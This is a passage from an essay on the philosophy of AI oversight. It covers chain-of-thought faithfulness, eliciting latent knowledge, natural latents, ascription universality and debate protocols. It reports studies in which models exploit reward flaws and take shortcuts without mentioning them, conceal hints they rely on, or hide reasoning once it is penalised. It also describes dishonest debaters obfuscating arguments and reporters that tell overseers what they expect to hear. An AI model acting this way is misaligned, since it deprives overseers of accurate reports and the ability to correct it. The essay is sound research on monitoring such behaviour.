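Another remedy is to test explanations more strictly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with the same structure as the loan, in which two units A and B each copy the input and the output is A ∨ B. If a circuit only has to reproduce the outputs, then A alone, B alone, and both together all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle the choice, because A alone and B alone are the same size. But if the explanation also has to predict what happens when someone sets A or B to 1 by hand, only the circuit with both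 units passes. More generally, if at least one explanation fits perfectly, requiring further predictions can reduce the number that do but can't increase it.

On this view, an explanation can be uniquely correct once researchers have specified which questions it must answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. In the small example, they knew which intervention would distinguish the candidate explanations, but finding such interventions in a large network is an open problem.

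*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that explanations of a network's output have a single target, the network's own computation, which is already an implicit explanation. On this view, a human explanation is faithful to the extent that its steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so giving the same outputs is not enough. This standard is stricter than the one that Méloux and colleagues' 85 circuits passed, and there is only one correct description at the level of weights and activations. But comparing a statement like "both files clean the text" with a layer's activations requires a map from one to the other, and Sutter and colleagues showed how much the result depends on the choice of map.

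### The reasons a model gives

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is the easiest source of reasons to use, since it is already in words. Chalmers compares it to a person thinking out loud, because the written steps feed back into the model's later reasoning. The account of the schoolbook method did not feed into the calculation, because the model produced it after finding the sum.

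The steps a model writes out may not be the ones that produced its answer, though. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which the answer often stayed the same after researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors into it. It concludes that the answer didn't depend on those steps. That conclusion about dependence is reasonable, but as the loan example shows, it doesn't settle what the reasons were, because the model might have had two routes to the answer, one through the text and one without it, either of which would have been enough.

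In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used a test that avoids this difficulty. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. They looked at cases where the model switched to the suggested answer, usually because of the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned using the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. In another experiment, they trained a model on tasks with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six tasks its reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

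Such percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure acknowledgement. *Lie to Me* (2026) used a keyword search and found mentions of the hint in 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning texts and 72.5% of its final answers. Its questions and hints differed from those behind the earlier percentages, and a keyword search is more lenient because it counts mentions of a hint even when the model doesn't admit relying on it. Several other models mentioned hints in their reasoning but almost never in their answers, so an overseer who saw only the answers would miss most of these reasons.

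*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) measured how much of a hint's effect on a model's answer passed through the written reasoning, and found a significant effect even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to write down only the arguments for one option. Those arguments would be real reasons for the answer, but the overseer would not learn why the model had considered only those.

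Training can make stated reasons less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that while it was training one of its Gemini models, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Feedback that reflects a model's reasons is therefore hard to give, because punishing bad reasons where the model states them can teach it to leave them out.

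### Reasons with no short statement

Even a perfectly candid model might be unable to state some of its reasons, such as statistical patterns with no short description in words. Shah and colleagues concede this and want oversight to take such reasons into account "even if they cannot be made explicit", but they don't explain in what sense a human could understand them.

A patch reviewer might look for 1,000 faint signs of trouble, such as an odd variable name or an unusually long line. Each sign adds 0.01 to a score, and the reviewer rejects any patch that scores 8 or more. If a patch has all 1,000 signs, it scores 10, and removing any single sign doesn't change the outcome. The rejection depends on a given sign only after 200 others have been removed, so each sign has a responsibility of 1/201. Under Halpern's revised definition, every set of 201 signs is a cause of the rejection. There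 are more than 10²¹⁶ such sets, too many to list, but "it had at least 800 of the 1,000 signs" covers them all.

So a reason can have a vast number of parts and still be easy to understand if a short rule describes it. In a real network, the signs would have different weights, affect each other and often have no names, so the shortest accurate statement of the reason might be almost as long as a description of the relevant part of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, saying that we understand a pattern when we can describe it more briefly than the data and use the description to predict new cases. They call it a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks use to generalise, and they argue that this kind of interpretability research cannot succeed if the conjecture is false. DeepMind's concession is in effect a plan for the cases where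 it is false.

"Understood all of the reasons" could still have a literal meaning in those cases, because the human in the parity standard has unlimited ability to reflect and could work through millions of weights. But no actual overseer could do this, and it would be hard to check whether a given piece of feedback matched what that human would have said.

Understanding could instead mean being able to predict what would change the output. Someone could do this by running a second copy of the reviewer, without understanding anything about patches, like the person who predicts a go program's moves by running another copy of it. Or one could ask only how far to trust the reason. If 97% of the patches the reviewer rejected turned out to have flaws, that record is useful for grading its next rejection. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call this an extrinsic ground for believing the reviewer, because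 it rests on a track record and not on the content of the reason. It also helps little with patches that no human can check, because nobody can compile such a record for them.

A good track record could also hide a reason that the overseer would reject. Suppose one of the 1,000 signs is that the programmer has a foreign name. Removing this sign from the patch that scored 10 changes nothing, and its responsibility is only 1/201, but most people would want to know about it. The overseer could find it by changing the name on many patches, because the name decides the outcome whenever a patch has exactly 799 other signs. This test doesn't require a full account of the reviewer's reasons, but it works only for factors that someone can name and thinks to test.

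## Knowledge held in concepts the overseer lacks

The overseer could test the patch reviewer for bias against foreign names because people have the concept of a foreign name. A network may also rely on factors that match no human concept, and the overseer can't name those or ask about them. Philosophers call the set of concepts someone uses to describe the world an *ontology*. If a network's ontology differs from ours, it may be unclear what would count as correctly describing its knowledge in our words.

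### The vault and the diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, set out this problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagine an AI system that runs a building full of sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. The system relies on a *predictor*, which takes the camera's video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video that would follow. The system searches for actions whose predicted video people would judge to be good. Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might end with a thief taking the diamond while the camera films a picture of it, so the predicted video would look fine.

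To predict that video, the predictor apparently has to take the picture into account. Its developers therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer correctly when people can't be sure.

As a test case, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the humans both reason with a Bayesian network. Like a causal model, it has variables joined by arrows. The probability of a complete state of the world is a product with one factor for each variable:

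P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | the variables with arrows into xᵢ)

The predictor fixes the variables for the actions and the first part of the video, computes the probabilities of all the other variables, and uses them to predict the second part of the video. Real networks are much messier, but a training method meant to work whatever a model learns also has to work for one this tidy.

Training could produce two kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* converts the values of the predictor's variables into values of the human variables and answers from those. A *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions to infer what a person who saw them would believe.

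Suppose people think that thieves take the diamond in 1% of cases, and that 1% of thieves rig the camera so that it still shows a diamond. When they see a diamond on the video, they put the probability of a theft at

(0.01 × 0.01) / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0001

A human simulator will therefore answer that the diamond is there even if the predictor has inferred that the camera is filming a picture, whereas a direct translator will answer that the diamond is gone.

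A human simulator does well in training for the same reason as the evaluation simulator in Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem. It scores the same as a direct translator if people label every training case correctly, and higher if they make mistakes. Researchers still design training methods around the distinction between the human simulator and the direct translator. For example, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tells a model during training how good its evaluator is, in the hope that the model will later answer as it would for an ideal evaluator.

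### Trying to separate the two reporters

Christiano and colleagues propose a training method, look for a case in which it would fail, and then propose a better one. They first suggest having the vault's operator try to fool other people and then label the results. An operator who has exploited one of a hundred flaws in the camera's software knows what happened, while an observer may never think of that flaw. But a reporter that simulates an extremely thorough human, who checks for all hundred flaws, would also get these cases right. It would go wrong only when the tampering relied on something no human knows, such as an undiscovered fact about transistors.

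AI assistants could perhaps teach people that fact. Debate is one of the methods meant to make this possible, and Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such methods work perfectly. They object that training may find a pattern using far fewer resources than it takes to turn that pattern into science people understand. A model that predicts how proteins fold might be much easier to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. This is a serious objection to amplified oversight because it applies even if debate works as well as its designers hope.

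People could instead skip the science and adopt whichever concepts best predict the videos. In the worst case, these concepts include neither "diamond" nor "robber", a problem called *ontology mismatch*. People who used them could predict every frame and still be unable to say whether the diamond was there.

The other strategy is to penalise human simulators for how they work. A human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, so developers could favour simple reporters. That fails if the predictor is so large that translating from it is more complicated than imitating a person. A human simulator also needs the predictor's finished video, whereas a direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed where the diamond is, so developers could favour reporters that use only early results. But suppose a robber rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can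 find out. The predictor can then compute that people will think the diamond is safe before it computes whether he will take it, and a reporter that uses only early results could answer "safe" at that point.

Christiano and colleagues considered several of the proposals promising, but they found at least one counterexample to each. Christiano gave a roughly 50% chance that some method works in the worst case.

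### Is there always a correct translation?

All of these methods aim to produce the direct translator, which assumes that there is a correct translation for it to give. In one of the report's examples there clearly is. People describe the diamond's location with a variable D, whose values include "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor has no such variable. For every position it stores what is there, which we can write as m(x, y, z). The translation takes two steps:

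1. Find every position where m(x, y, z) = diamond.
2. Set D to the option that covers those positions.

So a model can know where the diamond is without storing anything like the sentence "the diamond is in the vault". The predictor may never have compared the diamond's position with the walls of the vault, but that calculation is so small that few people would say the predictor doesn't know the diamond is there. Even here, the translator needs a rule for when a robber is still in the vault with the diamond in his pack, since two of the options then apply.

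The translation becomes harder if the predictor stores only the kind of atom at each position, because the translation must then specify which carbon atoms count as the diamond. Under translation A, the diamond is the crystal traceable, moment by moment, to the one the owner bought. Under translation B, it is the atoms the owner bought, wherever they are now.

| What happens | Where the diamond is on translation A | Where the diamond is on translation B |
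|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches it | In the vault | In the vault |
| A robber drives off with it | With the robber | With the robber |
| A robber swaps it for a glass copy | With the robber | With the robber |
| Over several years, a machine replaces every atom with a new one, and a robber puts the old atoms back together at home | In the vault | With the robber |

Christiano and colleagues mention the slow replacement of atoms as a borderline case of robbery, and the reassembly comes from the ship of Theseus puzzle. The predictor may know the position of every atom and so lack no information. The translations give "the diamond" different meanings, and our past use of the word fits both. Examining the predictor more closely would not help us choose between them, because it can predict the video without either concept.

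In other cases, a human concept has no counterpart in the model. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that predicts the future of a society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what individual people believe. If someone asks whether the mayor believes a rumour, the AI may be able to predict what she will say about it, but no part of its model is about her beliefs. People would also have no words for the principles it does use. Christiano and colleagues worry most about reasoning so messy that people would not recognise it as using concepts at all.

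They describe the ideal translation as two steps, from the predictor's variables to reality and then from reality to the human variables. They concede that they have "no precise way to specify what these functions should do" and can't say why such functions should exist. In the last row of the table, the first step works perfectly, but the second has no single answer. If the predictor's concepts are strange enough, the first step may fail as well. A reporter free to choose any translation could also make the trainers' answers true by matching "diamond" to something else, as with Quine's translation manuals and Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps.

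### Keeping to clear cases

Christiano and colleagues deal with this by leaving unclear cases out, and call what remains *narrow elicitation*. A training method fails only if the model gives a clearly wrong answer to a straightforward question while knowing better. They have no formal definition of knowing better, but they list features that together would be strong evidence of it:

- The question is about something in the world whose effects people roughly understand.
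- The model can predict how people talk about that thing.
- Some feature of its computation varies reliably with the thing, and the model performs better because of this.
- In the case at hand, the model's output scores much better than it would if its wrong answer were true.

This is narrower than DeepMind's definition because the model must benefit from the information, whereas DeepMind only requires that a probe can find it. In a later online exchange about the report, Christiano said that a model knows the value of X when it behaves differently depending on X in order to get a lower loss (a better score in training). He granted that this "definitely isn't well-defined", called it the main way in which the whole problem is not well defined, and said he would love to fix it. He thought researchers could work for now on cases where the model obviously knows the answer.

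Taken literally, the criterion could exclude the fact the overseer most wants to learn. Once a picture covers the camera, nothing that happens behind it affects the video, so a predictor scored only on the video would not score better by working out whether the thief then takes the diamond. It may know that someone has tampered with the camera but not whether the diamond is still there. A report of tampering would still be enough reason for an overseer to reject the plan.

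Some borderline cases also raise a question that has a clear answer. If someone replaces a chair piece by piece with identical parts, it may be unclear whether it is still the same chair, but it is clearly false that nothing has happened to it. Similarly, if a machine has replaced the diamond's atoms, either answer from the reporter about where the diamond is would be acceptable, but an answer that nobody has touched it would be false.

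A translation can be useful even when the human concept is mistaken. Suppose people believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu, while the AI models disease in terms of viruses. Ten guests then fall ill after a party. Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to say that miasma was present if the guests had caught a virus, and that it was absent if someone had poisoned them. They admit that the boundary is fuzzier here and would not count a wrong answer about miasma as a decisive failure.

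"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that narrow elicitation may be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. A system that keeps people alive, healthy and free to think can leave the hard questions to them. If it becomes unclear whether the people in a predicted future are alive or healthy, something has already gone wrong, so the system can reject that plan without resolving the question. This is a good argument that narrow elicitation can help avoid disasters that people could recognise if they knew the facts.

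The parity standard requires more, because it covers all the reasons for an output. Christiano and colleagues accept "it happened by chance" as an answer about causes outside the human picture of the world. In their example, someone asks Bob for a random number, and he says seven because tiny machines in his brain have influenced a neuron. People never expected a further explanation, so "randomness" is an acceptable answer. But if the machines made him say that Paris is the capital of France, it would be wrong to say that he remembered it from school. An overseer who asked why the coding agent chose one design over another could similarly be told that it was chance when the agent had a reason that no human concept fits. Narrow elicitation would count that answer as a success, though the overseer would have learned nothing about the reason.

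### Extending a concept without limit

There is an argument that a reliable solution would be suspiciously powerful. An *automated ontology identifier* would take a predictor and a limited set E₀ of easy cases with human answers, and produce a reporter for one yes-no question. The reporter would be guaranteed never to say "yes" when the true answer is "no", and to say "yes" in at least one case outside E₀.

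The new "yes" must be correct, so the developers can add that case to the easy set and run the method again. This gives a growing series of sets:

E₀ ⊂ E₁ ⊂ E₂ ⊂ …

If one can always find a predictor that computes something useful for the next step, the process has no natural stopping point before it covers every case. A finite list of easy factual answers would then determine how to apply a concept everywhere, including cases where people would have to decide how to extend it.

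Such decisions often depend on what people care about. Suppose an operation turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but the dog will starve because it can no longer digest ordinary food. A reporter that learned "healthy" from normal dogs might classify this one as healthy. Yet it should not treat every geometrical change as dangerous. Turning the dog around does no harm, and few owners would mind if someone mirrored their diamond. Answers about ordinary dogs don't obviously show which changes matter for which things.

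Someone who finds this conclusion absurd has to reject one of the assumptions. They could deny that the reporter can always go beyond the easy set, or that it never wrongly says "yes". The second assumption is demanding, because if each round had a 1% chance of introducing an error, the chance of 100 rounds without one would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. They could also deny that a true boundary exists, so that for some cases there is no fact about whether the dog is healthy or the diamond is in the vault.

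One can deny the boundary for unclear cases without denying it everywhere, which would leave the reporter no correct answers to give. The reporter could then answer "unclear" about the mirrored dog, and a system that chose only plans with a clear "yes" would never carry out the operation. A defender of the argument can reply that the reporter still has to identify which cases are unclear, and that this too depends on what people value. That seems right, but a cautious reporter doesn't need to find the exact limit. It can answer "yes" only in cases well within the limit, though the system would then reject some harmless plans.

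The argument is also not an impossibility proof. Each round could extend the easy set by half as much as the round before, in which case even endless repetition would add no more than twice what the first round added. The argument's assumptions are also plausible mainly for cases with clear answers, while its surprising conclusion is about cases without them.

### Concepts that must be translatable

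Despite the translation failures in the examples so far, concepts often match in practice. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things a word could refer to. Researchers also find many recognisable concepts inside neural networks, and can sometimes merge parts of separately trained networks successfully. Wentworth and Lorell start from Quine's problem of rival interpretations and ask when one agent can be certain that another has the information needed to express the first agent's concept.

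They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable of their own. Alice's variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0

The first condition, mediation, means that once Alice knows Λ, she can learn nothing more about one part from the other. The second, redundancy, means that she could work out Λ from either part alone. The temperature of a gas in a closed container roughly meets both conditions. She could work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and the detailed motions in distant chunks are otherwise unrelated.

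The main theorem is that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, then any variable Bob uses determines it, as long as Bob's variable also accounts for the whole connection between the two parts. This is because information that can be read from either part alone is shared between them, and everything they share has to pass through Bob's variable. Conversely, Alice can be certain of a translation only if her variable can be read from either part alone, because Bob might use the complete state of X₁, or that of X₂, as his variable.

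The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Suppose all biases of a coin are equally likely beforehand. Bob describes the coin by its exact bias, while Alice says only whether heads or tails came up more often in a batch of 1,000 flips. A second batch nearly always gives her the same answer, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that Bob's description leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, where one bit would be complete ignorance.

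If a human concept such as "diamond" is a natural latent, an AI that models the same parts of the world well enough has the information to answer questions about it, which would help with the vault. But for the overseer to express the AI's reasons in human terms, the *AI's* concept has to be a natural latent. If both concepts are natural latents, each determines the other.

The theorem applies only where the two agents already agree in their predictions, but people want the vault's AI because it predicts better than they do. Natural latents also don't always exist. The theorem proves that a translation exists, but it doesn't show how to find it or guarantee that it is short enough to use. Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which variables.

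Tampering poses a further problem if the two parts of the world are pictures from two cameras. Normally either picture reveals whether the diamond is there, but neither does after a thief has rigged both cameras. Both pictures still show a diamond, so the guarantee covers this shared appearance and not whether the diamond is present. One could choose physical parts of the room instead of pictures, but people would then need to predict those parts as well as the AI does, without cameras they could trust.

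### Judging a reason that has no human name

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later tried to avoid the need for translation. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts from an explanation of why a model normally predicts that the diamond will stay on camera, which is that diamonds tend to stay where they are. If the model makes the same prediction for a new plan and this explanation doesn't apply, something unusual is going on, and people can reject the plan without knowing what is unusual. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* lists what the method still needed: a formal notion of explanation, a way to find specific enough explanations, and a test of whether a given output occurred "because of" one of them. The method therefore requires a definition of "explains" instead of "knows". That could be progress, since one notion of explanation might work for every concept,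 but an overseer warned that the usual reason is absent still doesn't know the actual reason.

Suppose the coding agent rejects a patch because a quantity q is too high. The agent computes q from thousands of features of the program, and q predicts break-ins well but matches no human concept. If the overseer asks whether an attacker could steal passwords through the patch, and the agent answers truthfully, the overseer knows enough to grade the rejection. But under DeepMind's definition of misalignment, it also matters whether the designers would endorse the agent's reason, and they can't decide that without some idea of what q is.

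They might be able to learn it. People once had no concept of temperature, only of hot and cold, and q may be a natural latent that nobody has noticed yet. With unlimited time, the human in the parity standard could presumably master q, but would acquire new concepts along the way and might have to decide how old ones, such as "safe", apply to cases nobody had considered. Two people who started with the same concepts could decide differently, so they could both understand the agent's reasons perfectly and still give different feedback. They would agree about clear cases, such as a patch that hands over everyone's passwords, but where they disagreed, the standard would not determine which of them the overseer should match.

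## Versions of the standard that need no single set of beliefs

The parity standard is about feedback, and an overseer can sometimes give the right feedback without settling what a model believed. Suppose the coding agent submits another patch, and the overseer can judge it only from what the agent seems to believe. Reading the agent's beliefs with a probe on its activations gives a 90% chance of a hidden flaw. Finding the beliefs that best explain which tests it ran gives 60%, and asking it directly gives 20%. Each is a reasonable way to ascribe a belief to the agent, and we can assume that no further fact makes one of them the right way.

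As in the example of the cautious patch reviewer, accepting a patch brings a benefit of 1, and a flaw causes a loss of L. If p is the chance of a flaw, the expected value of accepting the patch is 1 − pL.

| Way of ascribing the belief | Chance of a flaw | Value of accepting if a flaw costs 10 | Value of accepting if a flaw costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 90% | −8 | −0.8 |
| Explanation of the agent's tests | 60% | −5 | −0.2 |
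| Agent's own answer | 20% | −1 | 0.6 |

If a flaw causes a loss of 10, the overseer should reject any patch with more than a 10% chance of one. All three figures are above 10%, so the overseer should reject the patch whichever figure it uses. If a flaw causes a loss of 2, the threshold is 50%, and the overseer should reject the patch if it uses either of the first two figures but accept it if it uses the agent's own answer. The standard needs a determinate verdict, which is possible even when there is no determinate belief.

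How often this helps depends on the kind of feedback. Raters often compare outputs instead of accepting or rejecting them. Suppose a rival patch has a 40% chance of a flaw on every ascription. If a flaw costs 10, the overseer should reject both patches, but which is better still depends on the ascription, because the first patch's chance of a flaw is 20% on one ascription and 60% on another. Feedback on honesty is harder still. By Friedl and colleagues' definition, the statement "the patch is safe" is honest only if the agent thinks the chance of a flaw is at most 50%. The statement is therefore honest on the 20% ascription and dishonest on the other two, whatever a flaw costs.

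### Competing with every reasonable ascription

An overseer could aim to do at least as well as every reasonable account of the model's beliefs, without choosing between them. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tries to turn this aim into a definition, which he calls *ascription universality*. He doesn't assume there is a fact about what a system believes, and he expects different procedures to ascribe different beliefs even to the same person.

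The overseer, A, is a system that answers questions, perhaps a person with AI assistants or a debate with a human judge. To find out what A believes, people ask it. This would fail for someone who is lying or who speaks only Spanish, but it suits an overseer, whose answers are the part of it that people will use. The model is an arbitrary computation, C, and Christiano lists several ways to ascribe beliefs to it:

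- Put questions to C in some code and take its answers as its beliefs, or ask which beliefs about hidden facts would explain those answers.
- Assume that C is trying to achieve something and work out which beliefs would make its choices sensible. A chess program's moves might show that it takes a pawn to be worth three tempi (turns).
- Ask how C's output depends on the facts. If C outputs 1 for the number 113,327 and would have output 0 had that number not been prime, then C "knows" that it is prime.
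- Apply any of these methods to C in one setting only, or to one part of C. A system that answers differently in Spanish and in English then gets two sets of beliefs.

Most tests of belief that researchers have proposed for language models have a counterpart here. The method that assumes a goal corresponds to interpretationism, and treating each setting separately gives something like a row of an access table. The method that looks at dependence is the least clear, because a prime number could not have been composite. Christiano doesn't know whether this method can be made precise.

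He then has to say what it means for one set of beliefs to be better informed than another. It can't mean being closer to the truth on every question, because even someone who learns a true fact will usually become less accurate about something. So he defines it from the standpoint of a third party, whom we can call the judge. The overseer's beliefs 𝔼¹ *dominate* the ascribed beliefs 𝔼² if

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

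for every X and every Φ of a suitable kind. X is any quantity with a limited range, such as one that equals 1 if the patch has a flaw and 0 if it doesn't. 𝔼¹[X] is then the overseer's probability of a flaw, 𝔼²[X] is the probability ascribed to the model, and 𝔼 without a number stands for the judge's expectations. Φ is some simple piece of information about the other two sets of beliefs, such as "the overseer's figure is about 30% and the model's is about 90%". The left side is the judge's probability of a flaw after learning Φ. The right side is the figure the judge then expects the overseer to give. If they are always equal, the judge adopts the overseer's figure no matter what the model seems to believe.

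Suppose the overseer assigns each patch in a large group a 30% chance of having a flaw. If the judge expects flaws in 30% of the patches where the model's ascribed figure is 90%, and also in 30% of those where it is 20%, the ascription adds nothing to what the overseer knows. But if the judge expects flaws in 70% of the patches where the model's figure is 90%, the left side is 0.7 and the right side is 0.3, so the model has information that the overseer lacks.

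An overseer that passes this test can give good feedback. Let U(a) be the true value of an output a, and suppose the overseer rewards a with its own estimate, 𝔼¹[U(a)]. The model chooses a over b because a earns more reward. Let X = U(a) − U(b), and let Φ include the fact that the overseer's estimate of X is positive, along with any information about the model's beliefs. The right side of the equation is positive, so the left side is too. The judge therefore expects a to be the better output, even after learning what the model believed when it chose a, and so doesn't expect a trick by the model to succeed.

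No fixed overseer could dominate every computation, because there are always more sophisticated computations. Christiano therefore considers a family of overseers in which each overseer, A[C], is slightly more powerful than the computation C that it oversees. The family is ascription universal if every A[C] dominates all the beliefs that any reasonable procedure ascribes to C. In a practical version, A[C] could also use C as a hint. For instance, debaters might share the network's weights and activations throughout training.

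This is a demanding condition. Suppose training has found an opaque rule that predicted break-ins well on thousands of past patches. The judge can't follow the rule but has good reason to trust it, so an overseer that ignored it would fail the test. Christiano suggests that the overseer could infer from the same training data that the rule works, and follow its consequences. He worries much more about opaque computations like this, which "just work", than about a system that designs a new method for reasons the overseer could learn from it.

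### Which ascriptions are reasonable, and to whom

Christiano calls "reasonable" the biggest source of informality in his definition. His rough idea is that the procedure for ascribing beliefs should not do the difficult computation itself. The unlimited probe that solves chess from the coach's activations would break this rule, and no practical overseer could match it. The definition therefore needs a limit on computation, which DeepMind's probe test lacks.

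The limit only has to exclude overpowered ascriptions, though, whereas a theory of the model's true beliefs would also have to exclude foolish ones. Asked whether an addition program has beliefs, Christiano was happy to let a procedure ascribe to it beliefs about which operations please God. Such beliefs do the overseer no harm, because the judge has no reason to prefer them to the overseer's answers. This also weakens another reader's objection that we prescribe beliefs to imperfectly rational agents more than we discover them, because if several prescriptions fit, the overseer has to do as well as each.

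Some cases are borderline. Suppose C predicts events in a room containing two people, Alice and Bob, by simulating every atom. It isn't clear whether a procedure that extracts beliefs about Alice and Bob from the atoms is reading them off or working them out. If the procedure counts as reasonable, the overseer needs a *bridging hypothesis* that connects the atoms with the people. Christiano hopes that finding one is not much harder than finding the physics was, but this is the same translation problem as in the example of the vault and the diamond.

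Christiano also admits a second gap, which is that the definition depends on the judge. The overseer has to know everything the judge knows, because otherwise the judge would sometimes overrule it. One reader pointed out that this is impossible if the judge has just thought of a random number. Christiano accepts that a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from his standpoint unless he believes she knows everything he does. Similarly, engineers at Google might rightly conclude that their system is universal from their standpoint, while a user with different beliefs might not.

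One could instead take the standpoint of a judge who knows less. Christiano imagines being told that, if he knew little chemistry, he would expect an AI system to turn out well. He thinks this should be quite reassuring, even though it doesn't rule out a disaster that any chemist would have foreseen. He would prefer a definition that doesn't depend on a judge, but suspects that it would need an account of justified belief, which philosophers have long sought without finding one adequate for this purpose.

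A more basic worry is that the equation also holds for a judge who trusts the overseer blindly. Satisfying it shows only that the judge has no reason to expect trouble, not that there will be none. Christiano defends this weaker result by arguing that people worry about AI because they expect something bad to happen, so a technique that removes their reasons for expecting it has dealt with the concern. This defence is reasonable when the judge is careful and well informed. Christiano also notes that among a great many computations, one may fool the overseer by luck. He proposes applying the test to the whole process that selected the computation, much as DeepMind includes the training process in its definition of intrinsic reasons.

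Ascription universality drops the requirement that the overseer understand the reasons for the output. The overseer only has to make the model's information redundant, and it may reach the same conclusions in a different way. It would need to know why the agent wrote "safe" only if, under some reasonable ascription, the agent itself knows why. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by one method and described another, which suggests that models often lack this knowledge. The definition also depends on a judge's trust in the overseer rather than on a fact about the model, so two competent judges can disagree about whether an overseer qualifies.

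### What an opponent could show

Debate grades an output by whether an equally able opponent could show a judge that something is wrong with it, which avoids ascribing beliefs to the model that produced it. In the login page case, the company could not tell whether the agent knew about the hole when it reported that the patch was safe. A second copy of the agent, assigned to find faults, would point to the faulty line and win the debate. The patch would therefore get a low grade under all three accounts of what the agent knew.

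*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a debate could go. The reviewing copy claims that a function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The coding copy defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, denying that a library the code calls behaves as claimed. The coder cites the documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now only has to check which version is installed, which doesn't require understanding the patch.

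This works if the opponent can find the faulty step. A dishonest debater can prevent that by breaking an easy question into parts that are too hard for anyone, which researchers call the *obfuscated arguments problem*. The standard illustration uses a large number x that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows both debaters that x is not prime, but no known method finds its factors quickly. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and asserts that each range contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one assertion is false, but the honest debater can only guess which one to challenge. Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had come up in experiments on debate.

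The example shows that "what the opponent can show" may fall far short of what the opponent knows. Both debaters know that x is not prime, but the judge may still hear no proof of it. An earlier design, from 2024, solved this by making debaters write out the full argument in a form that people could check. But a coder would then have to document every part of the program in advance, which would remove most of the advantage of debate.

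### Putting probabilities on the steps

In prover–estimator debate, which dates from 2025, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into a few subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only says how likely each combination of them is to be true. Alice then has to say in which direction Bob's earlier estimate was wrong, and she chooses the subclaim to pursue in the next round. In round k, she receives

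reward = ρ⁻ᵏ · s · (v − p)

and Bob loses the same amount. Here p is the probability Bob gave to the current claim in the round before, and s is +1 if Alice says it was too low, −1 if she says it was too high and 0 if she says it was about right. The protocol draws answers to the new subclaims at random from Bob's probabilities, and v is 1 if those answers make the claim true and 0 if they don't. Rounds count down from d to 0, so when ρ is above 1 the stakes rise by that factor each time. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

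If Bob first called a claim 30% likely and his figures for its parts imply 80%, Alice can say "too low" and gain 0.5 times the stake on average. Bob therefore has to be consistent, but he doesn't have to know where the flaw is. Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true while remaining certain that they are not all true. Whichever one Alice picks will probably be true, so his figure is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, it will be off by at most about 0.01, so she gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

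Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in this game, an honest Alice with a suitable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob. They also prove that if Alice is dishonest, some Bob with not much more computing power than hers can keep her average reward close to that amount multiplied by how often her answers are right. Training that rewards both debaters this way should therefore favour correct answers, provided it finds the right kind of equilibrium. If no suitable arguments exist, Alice's reward stays low, so the developers can see that training has failed.

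A suitable argument has to meet two conditions. The first is that some prover can answer nearly every question that could come up in the breakdown. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that in this case an AI "in some sense" knows the answer. This brings back belief ascription in its simplest form, which is asking a question and checking the reply. But the theorem uses it only to guarantee that honest provers win, and a dishonest prover can lose without anyone establishing what that prover knew.

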